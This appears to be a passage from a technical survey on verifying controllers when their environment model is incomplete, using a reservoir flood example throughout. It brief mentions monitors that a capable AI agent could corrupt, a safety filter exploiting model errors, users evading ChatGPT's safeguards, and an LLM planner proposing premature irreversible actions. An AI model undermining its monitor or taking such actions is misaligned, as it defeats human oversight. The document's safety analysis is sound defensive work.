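Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration errors from situations that will be more common in future. If storms make up 10% of the calibration hours but will make up 30% of future hours, each storm error counts three times as much. The method assumes that engineers know how the frequencies will change. It also assumes that the calibration data contain every kind of situation that will occur, because weighting cannot account for a surge that is missing from the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that the weights are hard to calculate when a situation has many variables.

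Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. It requires no assumptions about how conditions will change, but it does require prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right. It guarantees only the long-run share of misses, so the forecasts could be wrong in every hour of a day-long storm, right for the next 99 days, and still achieve 99% coverage. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a flood at the reservoir on the first miss.

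Robust conformal prediction chooses a margin that works for every distribution within a distance r of the calibration data. In the simplest version, the probability of any event can change by at most r. To keep 99% coverage when r is 0.5%, engineers use the 99.5% quantile, which requires at least 199 calibration runs. If r is 1% or more, no margin is certain to be wide enough, because 1% of cases could be surges larger than any on record. Other versions allow a finite margin by limiting how much larger the errors can become.

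Someone still has to choose r. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this requires prior knowledge. They reduce the problem by assuming that the shift depends on an observable variable, such as traffic density. A generative model produces calibration errors for the current value of that variable, so r has to cover only the difference between the generated errors and the real ones.

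In tests with a simulated car and two moving obstacles, the robust margins kept coverage at the 90% target in all ten shifted environments, including five that the generative model had not seen in training. A margin from one fixed set of calibration data led to frequent safety violations when the car planned only once, at the start. However, the unseen environments were close to the training ones, and the method doesn't yet handle shifts that the car's own behaviour causes. A reservoir controller would also need to observe something that revealed the dam's activity.

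### Trials in a simulator

A computer could quickly simulate three million hours of reservoir operation, but the rule of three would put an upper bound only on how often the controller floods the simulated reservoir. Domain randomisation and adversarial testing can make simulated trials more varied or harder, but they can't test conditions the simulator can't produce. Wang and colleagues add that the value of such evidence depends on how independent the simulator is of the system under test.

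Dolgov measured how far a bound's coverage can fall between computer-generated and real images. A deliberately simple neural network learned to estimate a satellite's orientation from computer-generated images, and conformal prediction gave regions with 90% coverage on such images. On real images of a model satellite, the regions contained the true orientation only 21–38% of the time in diffuse light and 9–15% in harsh light. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) warns that the output gives no sign of this kind of failure, because the regions still have a plausible size and shape. Recalibrating on labelled real images would restore the guarantee, but such images are not available in orbit.

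#### Measuring the gap with paired trials

Where real trials are possible, engineers can run the same action from the same starting state in the simulator and in reality, and record the difference. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, did this with a four-legged robot and with small wheeled robots. If they take the largest gap in N independent pairs, then a new gap exceeds it with probability at most ε, with confidence

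1 − (1 − ε)^N

The rule of three can also be applied to the gap between predicted and observed outcomes. If the largest gap between predicted and observed reservoir levels in 299 sampled hours is 0.1 m, engineers can have 95% confidence that the gap is no larger in at least 99% of similar hours. They can then test the controller in a simulator that adds disturbances of up to 0.1 m. But up to 24% of days could still include an hour with a larger gap, and the bound holds only for the mix of states and actions that they sampled.

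A single number for the gap between simulator and reality may also be too crude, since a simulator can be accurate when the water is low and inaccurate when it is near the limit. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the gap separately for each state and action, using a Lipschitz constant to extend the bound to points between the samples. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) instead estimates how the gap varies across scenarios, which could give, for example, a level that the gap stays below in 95% of them.

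Paired real and simulated trials can also correct a simulator's average result. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) take the average score over many simulated trials and add the average difference between real and simulated scores in the pairs. If a robot averages 0.80 in simulation and real scores average 0.10 lower than simulated ones in the pairs, the estimate is 0.70.

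In a test on a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, 60 pairs of real and simulated trials plus 700 extra simulations gave a 90% confidence interval 0.16 wide for the arm's average score, compared with 0.187 from the 60 real trials alone. The method reduced the number of real trials needed by about 20–25% when simulated and real scores were reasonably well correlated, but did not reduce it in a test where they were almost uncorrelated.

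#### Using simulators without trusting them

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid however inaccurate the simulators are. For each possible value of a robot's average score, an imaginary gambler bets on the real trials at odds that would be fair if that value were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. If the gambler does reach that sum, the value can be ruled out with 95% confidence.

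The method uses the simulators only to choose how much to bet. Good choices rule out wrong values sooner. If the choices are poor, the interval is wider but still valid. In tests on synthetic data and real robots, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those from the comparison methods, and about a third narrower when there were at most 30 real trials. The real trials must still be independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the robot.

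Even with perfect simulators, this method would be no faster than the rule of three for a rare flood. When the gambler bets against a flood probability of p per hour, each hour without a flood multiplies the money by at most 1/(1 − p), so reaching 20 times the starting sum takes about 3/p flood-free hours. For a rate of one in a million, that is three million real hours. Similarly, paired trials would need three million paired hours without a disagreement to show that the simulator and the reservoir disagree about floods less than once in a million hours.

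## Monitoring for departures from the model and falling back

If the reservoir starts to behave in a way that its model rules out, the proof about the model no longer applies, but the controller carries on as before. Engineers can add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether observations still fit the model's assumptions, and a fallback, a simple, trusted behaviour that takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. This allows a guarantee that expects the model to fail at times, under three conditions:

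- The departure from the model affects something that the monitor measures.
- The monitor detects it in time.
- A safe fallback exists from the state that the system has reached by then.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update control software while it was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

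*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. If engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one, they can still use the fast one. A verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the items instead.

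A command to a machine is harder to check than a sorted list, because it may be impossible to tell in advance whether the command is the right one. The monitor therefore checks only whether the safe controller could recover from the state that the command would lead to. If so, the monitor allows the command, even a poor one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has complex flight-control software and a secondary controller based on the much older 747. The complex software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. A fallback can also be a single manoeuvre, such as the roll and pull-up in the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes.

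At the reservoir, the fallback is to open the gate and leave it open. A surge can still raise the level by 1.5 m, so the fallback works only if it starts when the level is at 8.5 m or below. If the monitor checks once an hour, the untrusted controller may hold water only up to 8.0 m, the same limit that worst-case planning gave.

The untrusted controller may act only where the fallback can still keep the system safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that the controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region from which the fallback can recover. If the certified region is smaller than the real one, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. The paper's design for mobile robots calculates the region during operation, for the current conditions, and switches between several safe controllers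 to enlarge it.

### Shielding

A shield checks each proposed action and blocks any that could take the system out of the safe region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) shows how to generate shields automatically from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, so engineers can retrain the controller without rebuilding the shield. Shielding also improved learning in most of the experiments.

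The main drawback is that somebody must supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. The paper argues that no method can avoid this requirement if the permitted actions depend on the state. A shield built from the original reservoir model would allow the controller to hold water at 9.6 m, because that level is safe in that model. Guardrails that use a language model to predict consequences have the same weakness, and usually no proof supports their predictions.

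### ModelPlex

A shield enforces a model without testing whether the model is right. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method that does both, with a water tank that must not overflow as the running example.

The simplest alarm would go off when the water passes its limit, but by then the tank has overflowed. ModelPlex instead tests whether the model can explain each change that the sensors record. If some run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one, the safety proof covers that step. Searching through the model's possible runs would take too long during operation, so a theorem prover does the work beforehand and reduces the question to arithmetic. It also proves that any step passing the arithmetic test is one that the model allows. For the reservoir, the test would be

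previous level − release ≤ current level ≤ previous level + 0.4 − release

In practice the test needs a little slack for waves and gauge error. ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

- A model monitor applies a test like this one to the latest readings.
- A controller monitor checks whether the proof covers the action that the control software has chosen, and replaces the action if it doesn't.
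- A prediction monitor checks whether the action could lead to an unsafe state before the next reading, even if the environment departs from the model by up to a stated amount.

Somebody has to choose that amount. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee about the real system's future is possible if it could differ from the model without limit. An engineer who doesn't know about the dam might allow for 0.1 m of extra inflow an hour. The prediction monitor would then block holding above 9.5 m, but a surge that began at 9.5 m would still take the level to 10.5 m within an hour.

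Even the right allowance isn't enough if the monitor checks only one hour ahead. With an allowance of 0.6 m, the amount the dam adds, the monitor would permit holding at 9.0 m. A surge would then raise the level to 10.0 m in the first hour and to 10.5 m in the second, with the gate open. To prevent this, the engineers have to keep the reservoir in a region where the fallback works for as long as the departure can last.

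### How early the alarm must come

If a surge begins while the controller is holding water at 9.6 m, the next hourly reading is 10.6 m. The monitor correctly raises an alarm, but the reservoir has already flooded. If the surge had begun at 7.0 m, the reading would have been 8.0 m, above the permitted 7.4 m. The controller could then have opened the gate, and the level would have peaked at 9.0 m.

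More frequent readings help up to a point. The table assumes a three-hour surge with the highest ordinary inflow and a gate that opens as soon as the monitor raises the alarm.

| Delay before the alarm | Peak if the surge begins at 9.6 m | Highest level at which holding is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11.6 m | 8.0 m |
| 6 minutes | 11.15 m | 8.45 m |
| None | 11.1 m | 8.5 m |

Checking every six minutes instead of every hour makes another 0.45 m of storage usable. But holding the water at 9.6 m is unsafe with any monitor that detects the surge only once it arrives, because the gate releases water more slowly than the surge brings it in.

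A warning from upstream could arrive before the water does. At maximum ordinary inflow, it would have to come 15 hours ahead, because an open gate takes that long to lower the reservoir from 10.0 to 8.5 m. Three hours would be enough in dry weather, but that helps little if the dam releases water during storms. Monitoring therefore works only if there is already spare capacity.

The same problem affects moving robots, which need to keep enough spare distance to stop. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. Because its commands take time to carry out, it may not be able to stop in time.

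### When observations contradict a model

An alarm also gives information about which model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, use this information to choose among several models during operation. Each candidate model has a proof of which actions are safe in it and a ModelPlex-style monitor. The system takes only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. It discards a candidate as soon as an observation contradicts it, which can allow more actions.

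They proved that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. No observation can contradict the accurate model, so the system never discards it and always follows that model's restrictions. The proof also requires that at least one action is always safe under every remaining candidate. At 9.8 m the reservoir controller would have no such action if one of its candidates included the dam, so it would have to start at a lower level.

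The system can also choose actions that help rule out false candidates, as long as those actions are safe under every candidate. Suppose the engineers don't know whether the gate can release 0.5 m an hour or only 0.45 m. Releasing water for an hour in dry weather could settle the question. If the level falls by 0.5 m, the system can rule out the weaker gate, and the quiet period the reservoir needs between surges drops from 33 hours to 15.

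The model with the dam is harder to rule out. It allows surges at any time but doesn't require one in any particular hour, so no run of quiet hours contradicts it. The controller would go on allowing for surges indefinitely, whereas a guardrail that weighted the models by probability would eventually discard the one with the dam.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated adaptive cruise control, in which an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. Over 1,000 training episodes, their method had no crashes, while an earlier method based on a single model had 204. The true factor was among the candidates, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't test what happens when every candidate is wrong. In that case, observations could eliminate every model, and the basic algorithm would then treat any action as safe because no model would be left to rule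 it out. A practical version would need to switch to a fallback at that point.

### Safety filters built on learned models

For many tasks, nobody can write down the states from which a robot can still recover. If a robot arm yanks up the bottom of an open bag of sweets, there is a moment when none have spilled but the arm can no longer prevent it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* trains a network to recognise such unrecoverable states within a learned latent world model. The training data include labelled examples of visible failures, and the network learns from rollouts which earlier states lead to those failures whatever the robot does. If a proposed action would lead to an unrecoverable state, a learned fallback policy takes over.

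The learned monitor had an F1 score of 0.984 out of a possible 1, a measure that accounts for both false alarms and missed dangers. The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. These are good results for failures that are so hard to define. However, according to the paper, even a perfectly trained filter would give an assurance only relative to the data behind its world model and its failure labels.

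Seo and Bajcsy warn that the filter can also learn to exploit the model's errors, much as an ordinary planner does. In one example from their paper, *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, a simulated car has to avoid two obstacles, but the training data include no examples of it entering one of them. When the model simulates the car driving into that obstacle, the car suddenly reappears in a safe place. A filter trained on such rollouts would treat the obstacle as harmless.

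The uncertainty-aware filter treats unfamiliar situations as failures in themselves. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the filter measures how much they disagree beyond the randomness each one predicts. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the state counts as unsafe, and the fallback policy learns to steer away from it. In experiments with a robot arm, including one where a person used it to play Jenga, the filter detected potential dangers early and proposed safe, familiar actions.

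Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that a chosen share of familiar transitions, such as 95%, falls below it, which limits false alarms. It doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar situations, because the calibration data contain none. The networks may also make similar wrong predictions if a cause such as the dam is missing from all their training data.

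*When World Models Lie* (2026) presents a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes, and becomes more conservative as the errors grow. This should work well for errors that build up gradually, but at the reservoir the first large error would be the flood itself, so the filter would respond too late to prevent it.

No later check can restore information that the model has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent representation. The filter must make the same decision for both, so it either blocks a harmless action or allows a harmful one. A certificate for the latent model therefore doesn't automatically apply to the robot.

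### Checking before an irreversible action

Irreversible actions have to be checked beforehand, because an alarm afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a simulated rover that maintains an uncrewed lunar base. A language model plans the repairs, and a separate program decides which actions the rover may carry out.

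The program lets the rover take reversible actions based on unverified assumptions, because a mistake only wastes time. For example, the rover may drive to the shelf where the inventory lists a spare part and find the shelf empty. Before an irreversible action, the rover must confirm every precondition by measurement. If it can't do so in time, it stops and reports which action it couldn't take.

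In one mission, a power module has failed, and the only working replacements are in units that are switched on. Removing one permanently damages its connector, so the rover needs permission from Earth. A reply takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon. In one run, the language model proposed asking for permission 107 seconds too late to get a reply. The program stopped the rover almost immediately, with the module still in place.

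Huang and colleagues proved that the rover never takes an irreversible action whose preconditions are false, no matter how bad the plan or how inaccurate the inventory. The proof assumes that conclusive measurements are correct and that actions change only what their descriptions list. The rover took no hazardous action in 21,000 simplified trials that met these assumptions, including some with deliberately faulty plans and others with an inventory in which every entry was false. When the program instead allowed any action whose preconditions were not known to be false, the rover took a hazardous action in about 7% of trials.

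The researchers also ran 58 detailed simulations with a language model as the planner, and again no hazardous actions occurred. The model proposed an irreversible action too early 19 times in normal operation, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. The program withheld all 23. The extra checking usually took 5.7 seconds, the time needed to read a label.

The method tolerated some sensor error. In the detailed simulations, 0.72% of sensor readings were wrong. The simplified trials produced no hazardous actions at error rates of up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. These trials treated errors as independent, but a low sun could make several camera readings wrong at once.

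The proof also depends on a correct list of irreversible actions, and results from the same study show that this list is hard to write. The study treated picking up and putting down objects as reversible, but in five of the 58 detailed runs an item ended up off its support, where the rover could not retrieve it, and the planner gave up. The study also treated driving as reversible, although in 2009 the Mars rover Spirit broke through a crust and months of commands failed to free it.

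A policy can also learn to wait for information. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained to imitate a planner that tracks its uncertainty. In a simulated search task, the policy learned to delay an irreversible action until it had the information it needed. It succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with at most 5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. However, no separate program stops the policy if it acts too early.

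#### Adding to the model after a surprise

Xiao and colleagues designed a household robot whose language model generates new hypotheses when observations refute an existing one, using a record of earlier failures to avoid repeating them. Most hypotheses come with a condition for testing them; for instance, the robot must be holding a plate to test whether it is orange. A second model, which interprets images, then evaluates whether the hypothesis is true.

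This could eventually add a missing cause such as the dam to a model, but it is a poor way to discover a serious hazard. The system assumes that any hypothesis without a test condition is true. Testing a hypothesis can also be dangerous. For example, a controller could test whether 9.6 m is safe by holding water there until a surge came. The lunar rover's rule would restrict such experiments to reversible actions, but an incomplete model may not show which actions are reversible.

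### Slow harms and unsafe fallbacks

Some departures from a model are too gradual to detect from any single reading. Suppose silt slowly reduces the gate's maximum release from 0.5 m to 0.4 m an hour over a year. When the gate is open, the model predicts that the level will fall by between 0.1 and 0.5 m an hour. As long as inflow stays at or below 0.3 m an hour, the level still falls by at least 0.1 m an hour, so the monitor raises no alarm. But the fallback no longer works, because a surge that begins at 8.5 m with the gate open now raises the level to 10.3 m. Engineers could find this fault by measuring the flow through the gate directly, but only if they had considered that silt might build up.

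Other slow harms don't affect anything the monitor measures. The crop-spraying system whose model omits the river could poison the river for years while every reading from the field matched its predictions. By the time somebody tested the river, the fish might not recover even if the spraying stopped.

A fallback can also fail at the same time as the system it protects. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that adding redundant components doesn't remove faults that the components share. If the reservoir's only gauge sticks at 8.0 m, the controller, the monitor and the fallback all receive the same false reading. Sha also lists properties of the architecture that engineers need to verify, including that faults in the untrusted software can't corrupt the safe controller and that the safe controller runs on time. The first is harder to ensure when the untrusted software is a capable AI agent with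 access to the computer that runs its monitor.

Even a fallback that works as designed may be safe only in some circumstances. Stopping is a sensible fallback for a self-driving car on a quiet street but not on a railway crossing. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that runtime filters mostly deal with immediate dangers such as collisions, not with whether the vehicle can still complete its mission. At the reservoir, a false alarm in a drought could leave the gate open for 16 hours, which would drain all 8 m of water and leave the town with none to drink.

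## Verification and robustness methods compared

Proofs, statistical bounds and monitored fallbacks support definite claims about the real environment if their assumptions hold. For many learned controllers, developers instead vary the conditions during training or testing and report that the system fails less often. These robustness methods make failure less likely under varied conditions but do not prove a bound for the real environment. Their main advantage is that engineers can apply them to systems far too large to verify.

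### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains a policy across many versions of a simulator, with settings such as friction, mass or lighting drawn at random. The hope is that the real environment will resemble one of the versions. The policy maximises its average reward:

max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ stands for one random choice of settings and J(π, ξ) is the reward that policy π earns under it.

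Training for the highest average reward can favour an action that occasionally causes a disaster. Suppose the reservoir's engineers do include the upstream dam in their simulators, and a surge arrives in one of every 1,000 simulated hours. Holding water for an hour at 9.6 m earns 1 point, and a flood loses 500 points. Holding earns 1 − 500/1,000 = 0.5 points on average, so training favours it, although it floods the reservoir in every surge. If the penalty for a flood is 2,000 points, the average falls to −1 and training favours releasing. A worst-case planner would not hold the water in either case.

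Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, measured the benefits of randomising simulated training scenes in more than 10,000 trials on real robots. They trained a vision-language-action model on 100 simulated demonstrations for each of five tasks, with no real training data. Randomising the table height, camera position, background, lighting and clutter raised its success rate at ringing a bell from 2.7% to 49.7%. Randomising only the table height raised it to 36.9%, and randomising only the lighting raised it to 12.3%.

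On a hammer task, the same five changes raised the real-world success rate only from zero to 11.5%, although the policy succeeded in 49% of simulated tests under unfamiliar conditions. None of the five changed how objects move when a robot touches them, but the experiment doesn't show whether that explains the difference.

Training a controller over a range of parameters that includes the true values may not be enough to make it perform well. In *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, Rizvi and Tomar (2026) trained controllers for a simulated pendulum whose true mass was about twice what an engineer would have assumed, and whose true length was about one and a half times the assumed length. A second simulator stood in for the real pendulum. Training on the assumed values gave a score of −771, where higher scores are better. A single policy trained to cope with the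 whole plausible range, which included the true values, scored only −749. Using ten short measurement runs to estimate the mass and length gave −344.

Both simulators used the same equations, so the study tested wrong parameters but not missing causes. Randomisation can also help with changes in appearance and some kinds of hidden state. But the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that randomising over a narrow or broad range does not cover contact or execution effects that the simulator leaves out. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) lists theoretical work that bounds the gap between simulation and reality for some forms of domain randomisation. Any such bound needs assumptions about the real system, so it is a model-relative guarantee.

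### Penalising disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. If they disagree about an action's result, the action is probably unlike anything in their data. MOPO, a method from 2020 for learning from recorded data alone, uses this to discourage model exploitation. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, it subtracts a penalty from the reward:

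penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u is the model's uncertainty, typically measured by the disagreement, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied this idea to a four-legged walking robot, using an ensemble of five predictors. When λ was 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed on the actual dynamics, often with collisions or no walking at all. The robot walked when λ was 1 and mostly stood still when λ was 2 or more. The researchers also trained a walking policy on about one hour of data from the real robot and ran it on the hardware. Those data contained no falls or collisions, so the penalty worked partly by keeping the robot close to behaviour that was already safe.

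Disagreement does rise under some unfamiliar conditions. In *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on tasks outside the range of the data, it was 13 times higher for a simulated hopping robot whose tasks varied in friction and four times higher for a running robot whose tasks varied in speed.

#### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

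A prediction's expected squared error has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Disagreement among models measures how much they differ from their average (variance), not how far that average is from the truth (bias). It therefore gives no information about an error that all the models share.

Jiménez and colleagues describe an ensemble trained to learn a curve. In one region the data had almost no noise, but the networks failed to recover the true curve there because the training method favoured smooth curves. Their estimated epistemic uncertainty stayed low anyway. Jiménez and colleagues add that many ensembles capture only part of the variance. Retraining on the same data with new random starting weights shows the effect of those weights, but not the effect of different training data.

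Suppose five networks are trained on reservoir logs that contain no surge. They predict that holding water will raise the level by 0.39 to 0.41 m in a wet hour. During a surge, the true rise is 1.0 m. Each network is wrong by about 0.6 m, 30 times the largest difference between their predictions. The water level and the action resemble the training data, so nothing in the input would make the predictions diverge.

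Dalrymple and colleagues note that two components that each fail at a rate of 1/n fail together at a rate of 1/n² if their failures are independent. Networks trained on the same surge-free logs would fail together in every surge. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks that replace engineering simulations, gives the same warning about ensembles whose members are highly correlated.

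Disagreement can rank predictions usefully by error and still understate the size of the errors. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested the released version of the walking robot's model on simulated data. At 100 steps ahead, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step ahead and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single λ could correct it. One cause was that the five predictors shared 89% of their parameters. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated but still far too confident.

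#### What pessimism costs

A penalty also discourages good actions that are missing from the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two options. The data cover only the first, which gives a reward half the time. The ensemble's predictions vary roughly ten times as much for the second, so an agent with a large enough penalty never tries it, even if its average reward is higher. An agent that averages over the models tries it briefly and then keeps whichever option is better.

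Across 33 benchmark datasets, one method without penalties performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods, though it still used model disagreement to decide when to cut a rollout short. However, the benchmarks measure average reward, and trying an unknown option is harder to justify when it could cause serious harm, such as flooding a town.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, one network learns to control the system while another learns to disturb it in ways that worsen the controller's performance. This exposes the controller to harmful combinations of disturbances that random variation would seldom produce.

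What the controller learns depends on which inflows the adversary is allowed to choose. If the adversary must stay within the original limit, it will learn to choose 0.4 m an hour whenever the water is high, and the controller will never encounter a surge in training. If it can choose 1.0 m in every hour, it can flood the reservoir whatever the controller does, and the controller will learn little because every run ends in a flood.

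Lee and Lee (2026) describe in *Taming the Adversary* how overly strong adversaries make training unstable. To prevent this, they reward the adversary for the ratio of total cost to the total squared size of its disturbances. Doubling every disturbance then raises the adversary's reward only if the cost more than quadruples. On a simulated double pendulum, the resulting controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every level of force, including one beyond the adversary's limit in training. It also did best for eight of nine combinations of changed masses, although the adversary had only applied forces. Its advantage was smaller on an easier single pendulum.

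The results with changed masses suggest that adversarial training can prepare a controller for a change nobody listed in advance, if its effect resembles a disturbance the controller met in training. This protection has limits. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), another adversarially trained controller performed well as most physical parameters varied, but did worse when a pendulum's cart became much heavier.

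There is also some evidence from real robots. In *HyperSim* (2026), a person abruptly changed the target object's state while a robot was working. Adding adversarial simulated examples to the training data raised the success rate from 25% to 60%.

None of these methods proves what the worst case is. Lee and Lee state that their ratio provides no formal worst-case guarantee. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that an adversary that tries a finite number of environments can miss a worse one between them.

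### Adversarial search for failures

Adversarial search leaves the policy unchanged and looks for conditions in which it fails. A good search learns from near misses. Suppose the reservoir controller now releases water whenever the level is above 8.0 m, the policy that worst-case planning produced. The search varies the quiet period between two three-hour surges, with ordinary inflow at its maximum. After the first surge has filled the reservoir to 10.0 m, it finds the following:

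| Quiet period | Level when the second surge begins | Peak level |
|---|---|---|
| 18 hours | 8.2 m | 9.7 m |
| 16 hours | 8.4 m | 9.9 m |
| 14 hours | 8.6 m | 10.1 m |

Shorter gaps bring higher peaks, so the search finds a flood on its third attempt. Random tests might take hundreds of attempts if such short gaps were rare.

Hakim and Agrawal used this kind of search to create their altered versions of Hurricane Fiona. Like other simulated trials, it can't find failures that the simulator can't produce. For example, trying bad combinations of rainfall in a reservoir simulator would never reveal a dam that the simulator leaves out.

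Large fixed sets of test cases can also reveal failures, although they don't adapt to the system under test. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote 12,279 robot planning tasks with explicit danger conditions. For example, putting a knife on a table counts as dangerous if a child is nearby. The models received a description of the situation but not the danger conditions, and a program checked their plans. Of the 23 language models tested, the best planner failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one in about 28%. These models are now old, but the gap shows why a high success rate is poor evidence of safety. The program could also detect only the dangers written into the tasks.

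A search for failures that finds none provides weaker evidence than one that finds a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day.

### Two kinds of robustness claim

Some proofs about neural networks show that small changes to the input cannot change the output. Such a proof might show that the reservoir controller makes the same choice for every gauge reading within 0.05 m of 9.4 m, which is useful when the gauge has a small error. Similar proofs can show that slight changes to a picture do not change an image classifier's label.

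Certified robustness to bounded input noise does not protect against surprises in the environment. Suppose the gauge correctly reads 9.4 m, the controller holds, and the dam releases water, raising the level to 10.4 m. The proof covered that input, and the controller behaved as proved. Kim and Sreenath likewise treat this kind of robustness as separate from uncertainty about how the environment behaves.

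The term "robust optimisation" causes a different confusion, because it can refer to a proof or to a way of training. Kim and Sreenath start from an uncertainty set containing every distribution p whose divergence from the training simulator's distribution q is at most ε:

Σ p ln(p / q) ≤ ε

The lowest expected value V of the next state under any distribution in the set is then

max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) ln E_q[e^(−ηV)] − ε/η }

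This replaces a search over infinitely many distributions with a search over one number, η. Solving the resulting planning problem exactly gives a proven worst case for every environment in the set, which counts as verification.

For larger problems, Kim and Sreenath train one network to estimate η and another to estimate V. They also give more weight to simulators in which the policy does badly. This may well produce a better policy, but it is a training heuristic that doesn't prove a bound, because the networks' estimates have unknown errors. A verifier could still check the finished policy. For example, if adversarial training produced the rule of releasing water above 8.0 m, the worst-case proof for that rule would apply regardless of how the controller learned it.

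Even an exact solution protects only against the distributions in its set. If the simulator gives a surge a probability of 0.1% and the divergence limit ε is 0.01, the worst distribution in the set gives it about 0.8%. But if the simulator omits the dam and gives a surge no probability, every distribution in the set does the same for any finite ε, because any positive probability would make the divergence infinite.

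### Assumptions, results and costs

The last column of the table gives the largest setting among the studies already described, and larger ones may exist.

| Approach | What must be true of the world | What it delivers | If a cause is missing | Cost | Largest setting shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-relative proof | It behaves as the model allows | Proof that the specification holds, sometimes for unlimited time | The proof stops applying, with no warning | Expert modelling; false alarms | Encounters between two aircraft (ACAS X) |
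| Uncertainty set | It behaves like some member of the set | A proved worst case | Covered if its effects fall within the set | Lost performance; computation that grows exponentially with the number of variables | A robot with four state variables |
| Bayesian bound | A listed hypothesis is true and has enough prior probability | A limit on the probability of harm, with stated confidence | The limit may be zero just before a disaster | Many blocked actions; exact calculation impossible for very large classes | Ten options and 1,024 hypotheses |
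| Statistical bound | Future conditions resemble the recorded ones | A limit on the failure rate, with stated confidence | Covered only if it acted as often in the records | About 3/p failure-free trials to show a rate below p | A simulated car among pedestrians, with 1,500 calibration recordings |
| Monitor and fallback | Departures show up in time, and the fallback still works | Recovery before harm occurs | Covered if the monitor can detect its effects early enough | Spare capacity; unnecessary interventions | Flight control on the Boeing 777 |
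| Robustness training and testing | Real conditions resemble the simulated ones | Fewer observed failures, without a bound | May help if its effects resemble a trained disturbance | Heavy simulation; sometimes worse performance on any one system | Over 10,000 real robot trials by Jin and colleagues; 12,279 planning tasks by Zhang and colleagues |

Stronger results mostly come from smaller settings. The Boeing 777 is an exception because it has a simpler controller to fall back on.

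Uncertainty sets, statistical bounds and monitors can all cover a cause that nobody has named. When engineers suspect their list of causes is incomplete, it therefore makes sense to limit or measure total effects, such as inflow from all sources.

### Using the methods together

Suppose the reservoir's engineers return to their original model and policy, which allowed holding at 9.6 m. They search inflows above the model's limit of 0.4 m an hour for the smallest one that causes a flood, and find that any inflow above the limit does. The search can't reveal the dam, but it shows that safety depends on this limit with no margin. The engineers can now ask what could bring in more than 0.4 m an hour, which a map or a phone call might answer.

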